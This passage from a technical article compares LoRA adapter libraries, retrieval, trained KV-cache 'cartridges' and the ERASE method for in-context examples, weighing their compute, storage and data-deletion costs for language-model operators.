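The same reasoning gives a very different answer for a large cluster. AdapterSwap trained each adapter for ten passes over about 50 million tokens. If a training step takes three times as much computation as processing the text, as the estimate above assumes, training one adapter takes as much as processing 1.5 billion tokens. Three retrieved passages of 500 tokens add 1,500 tokens to a prompt, so the adapter starts to save computation only after a million questions. Retraining it after a deletion takes nearly as much computation as the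 original training. If people ask fewer than a million questions about the cluster between deletions, retrieval needs less computation.

Storage has the opposite pattern. A rank-2 adapter for one passage takes 4.72 megabytes with Llama-3-8B, more than a thousand times as much as the passage itself. In *Dynamic Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation for Test-time Knowledge Enhancement* (2025), storing such adapters took 18.66 gigabytes even for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A rank-64 adapter for a cluster of 50 million tokens takes about 320 megabytes, not much more than the text.

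*Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters* (2025) reduces storage and loading time by encoding a whole collection of documents in a few shared adapters, which stay loaded. But this gives up the main advantage of a library, because removing one document requires retraining adapters that also hold many others.

### Compressing the prompt

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, look for a middle way. When a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token, called the KV cache, to avoid computing them again. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the cache for 128,000 tokens takes up 84 gigabytes. Eyuboglu and colleagues train a much smaller cache, called a cartridge, for each body of text and leave the model's weights unchanged. The model generates conversations about the text, and they train the cartridge on these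 to make the model answer as if the full text were in its prompt.

On long documents, cartridges matched the quality of the full text with 38.6 times less memory on average and let a server generate text up to 26.4 times as fast. Training a cartridge for an eight-billion-parameter model took about half an hour on eight high-end GPUs.

They also compared cartridges with LoRA adapters that used the same amount of memory. On a test of translation from Kalamang, which has very little written material, a cartridge of about 0.6 gigabytes scored 4.5 points higher than the adapter. Larger adapters harmed unrelated knowledge. Accuracy on MMLU, a general test, fell from 54.7 to 45.3 per cent as the adapters grew, but only to 54.3 per cent with cartridges.

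Cartridges can also be combined without averaging. The researchers trained separate cartridges on companies' annual reports and joined them end to end, though only in pairs. The model answered questions about two companies better with both cartridges than with one. Joining keeps each cartridge's contents intact, whereas averaging adapters weakens each one. An operator can delete a whole cartridge, as with an adapter, but has to train a new one to remove only part of its text.

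### Teaching a task through examples

A document store supplies facts, but an operator may also want to teach a model a task, such as sorting patients' complaints by urgency. Operators usually do this by fine-tuning the model on solved examples, and they have to retrain it if someone withdraws an example. In *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning* (2024), Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues instead put a few examples in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. They published a revised version in 2025 as *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs*.

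Deleting an example from the prompt isn't quite enough for exact unlearning, because the whole dataset may have influenced which examples the system chose. Their method, ERASE, makes this choice easy to repeat:

1. Turn every example into an embedding.
2. Group the embeddings into k clusters with a version of k-means that rounds each cluster's centre to a point on a randomly shifted grid.
3. Put the example nearest to each centre in the prompt.

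With ordinary k-means, removing any example moves a centre slightly. Rounding the centres to a grid usually cancels this. With steps of 0.05, for example, a centre that moves from 0.412 to 0.409 still rounds to 0.40. The clusters are then the same as if the example had never been there, and the operator has to replace the example only if it was in the prompt. If a rounded centre does change, the operator repeats the clustering. Clustering a dataset twice as large takes twice as long, but a deletion is half as likely to require it, so the expected computing time per deletion doesn't grow with the dataset.

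The examples make every later question more expensive. Muresanu and colleagues therefore calculate how many questions the system can answer per deletion before ERASE costs more than fine-tuning and retraining:

break-even = (retraining cost − reselection cost) / (extra cost per question)

On a task about sports, retraining takes an average of 71 trillion arithmetic operations, and reselecting the examples takes almost none. Two examples in the prompt add 13.7 billion operations per question, which gives a break-even point of about 5,200 questions. With four examples, it falls to 2,600. On a task with long dialogues, two examples break even at only about 440 questions, going by the costs in the paper. (Its summary table prints 40, apparently by mistake.)

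These break-even points are low because the fine-tuning datasets were small and retraining took little compute. They also apply only when the operator handles each deletion separately. Fine-tuning takes less compute per deletion if requests can wait for a shared retraining run.

With three or four examples, ERASE was as accurate as fine-tuning on several of the 15 tasks tested, but the researchers can't predict which tasks will suit it. A few examples can show a model what kind of answer to give, but they can't include a hospital's whole price list. An operator could combine ERASE with a document store that supplies the facts, so that neither the task nor the facts require training.

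### Where adapters have an advantage

Fleshman and colleagues argue that retrieval can supply only as much text as fits in a prompt, while each of their adapters covers far more. They also note that models tend to overlook evidence in the middle of a long prompt. They left a direct comparison with retrieval to future work.

The size of a collection matters little when the answer is in one passage, because the retriever has to fetch only that passage. It matters more for questions about the whole collection, such as how a newspaper's coverage of a hospital changed over a year. An adapter trained on all the articles could have learned the trend, but little evidence shows that adapters answer such questions well. On ∞Bench, a test with documents of more than 100,000 tokens, Back and colleagues measured a word overlap of 24.4 for Qwen3-8B with one adapter and 32.8 with retrieval. On LongBench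 v2, the adapter scored 30 per cent and retrieval 20, but with about 30 questions, that is a difference of three answers.

Adapters may have an advantage when a question is too vague to match any one passage. AdapterSwap's router has to choose among 21 adapters, while a search of the same web pages would have to find the right page among about a million.

Adapters also suit changes that affect every answer, such as a specialist vocabulary or a way of writing medical letters. Examples in the prompt can teach some of this, but they take up space in every prompt. If an organisation will share an adapter but not the documents it was trained on, retrieval isn't possible. Fleshman and Van Durme designed LAG for cases where the knowledge is available only through adapters.

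### What the base model still knows

Deleting a topic's documents from a store, like deleting its adapter from a library, does not remove what the base model learned about the topic in pretraining. If the retriever finds nothing, the model may still answer from that knowledge. An operator can tell the model to answer only from retrieved passages, but this hides the knowledge rather than removing it.

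Old knowledge can also interfere with updates, because the model may give an outdated price even when the new price list is in its prompt. Tang and colleagues found that models followed the retrieved text more faithfully in such conflicts when the system also loaded adapters trained on that text. Using both is therefore useful for corrections, although the operator then has to update both the file and the adapter.

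For a dangerous topic, a document store needs a filtered base model, just as an adapter library does. The store also keeps the documents as readable text, so anyone who breaks into it can use them without a model. An adapter is harder to read, but an operator who wants to retrain it after a deletion has to keep the documents too.
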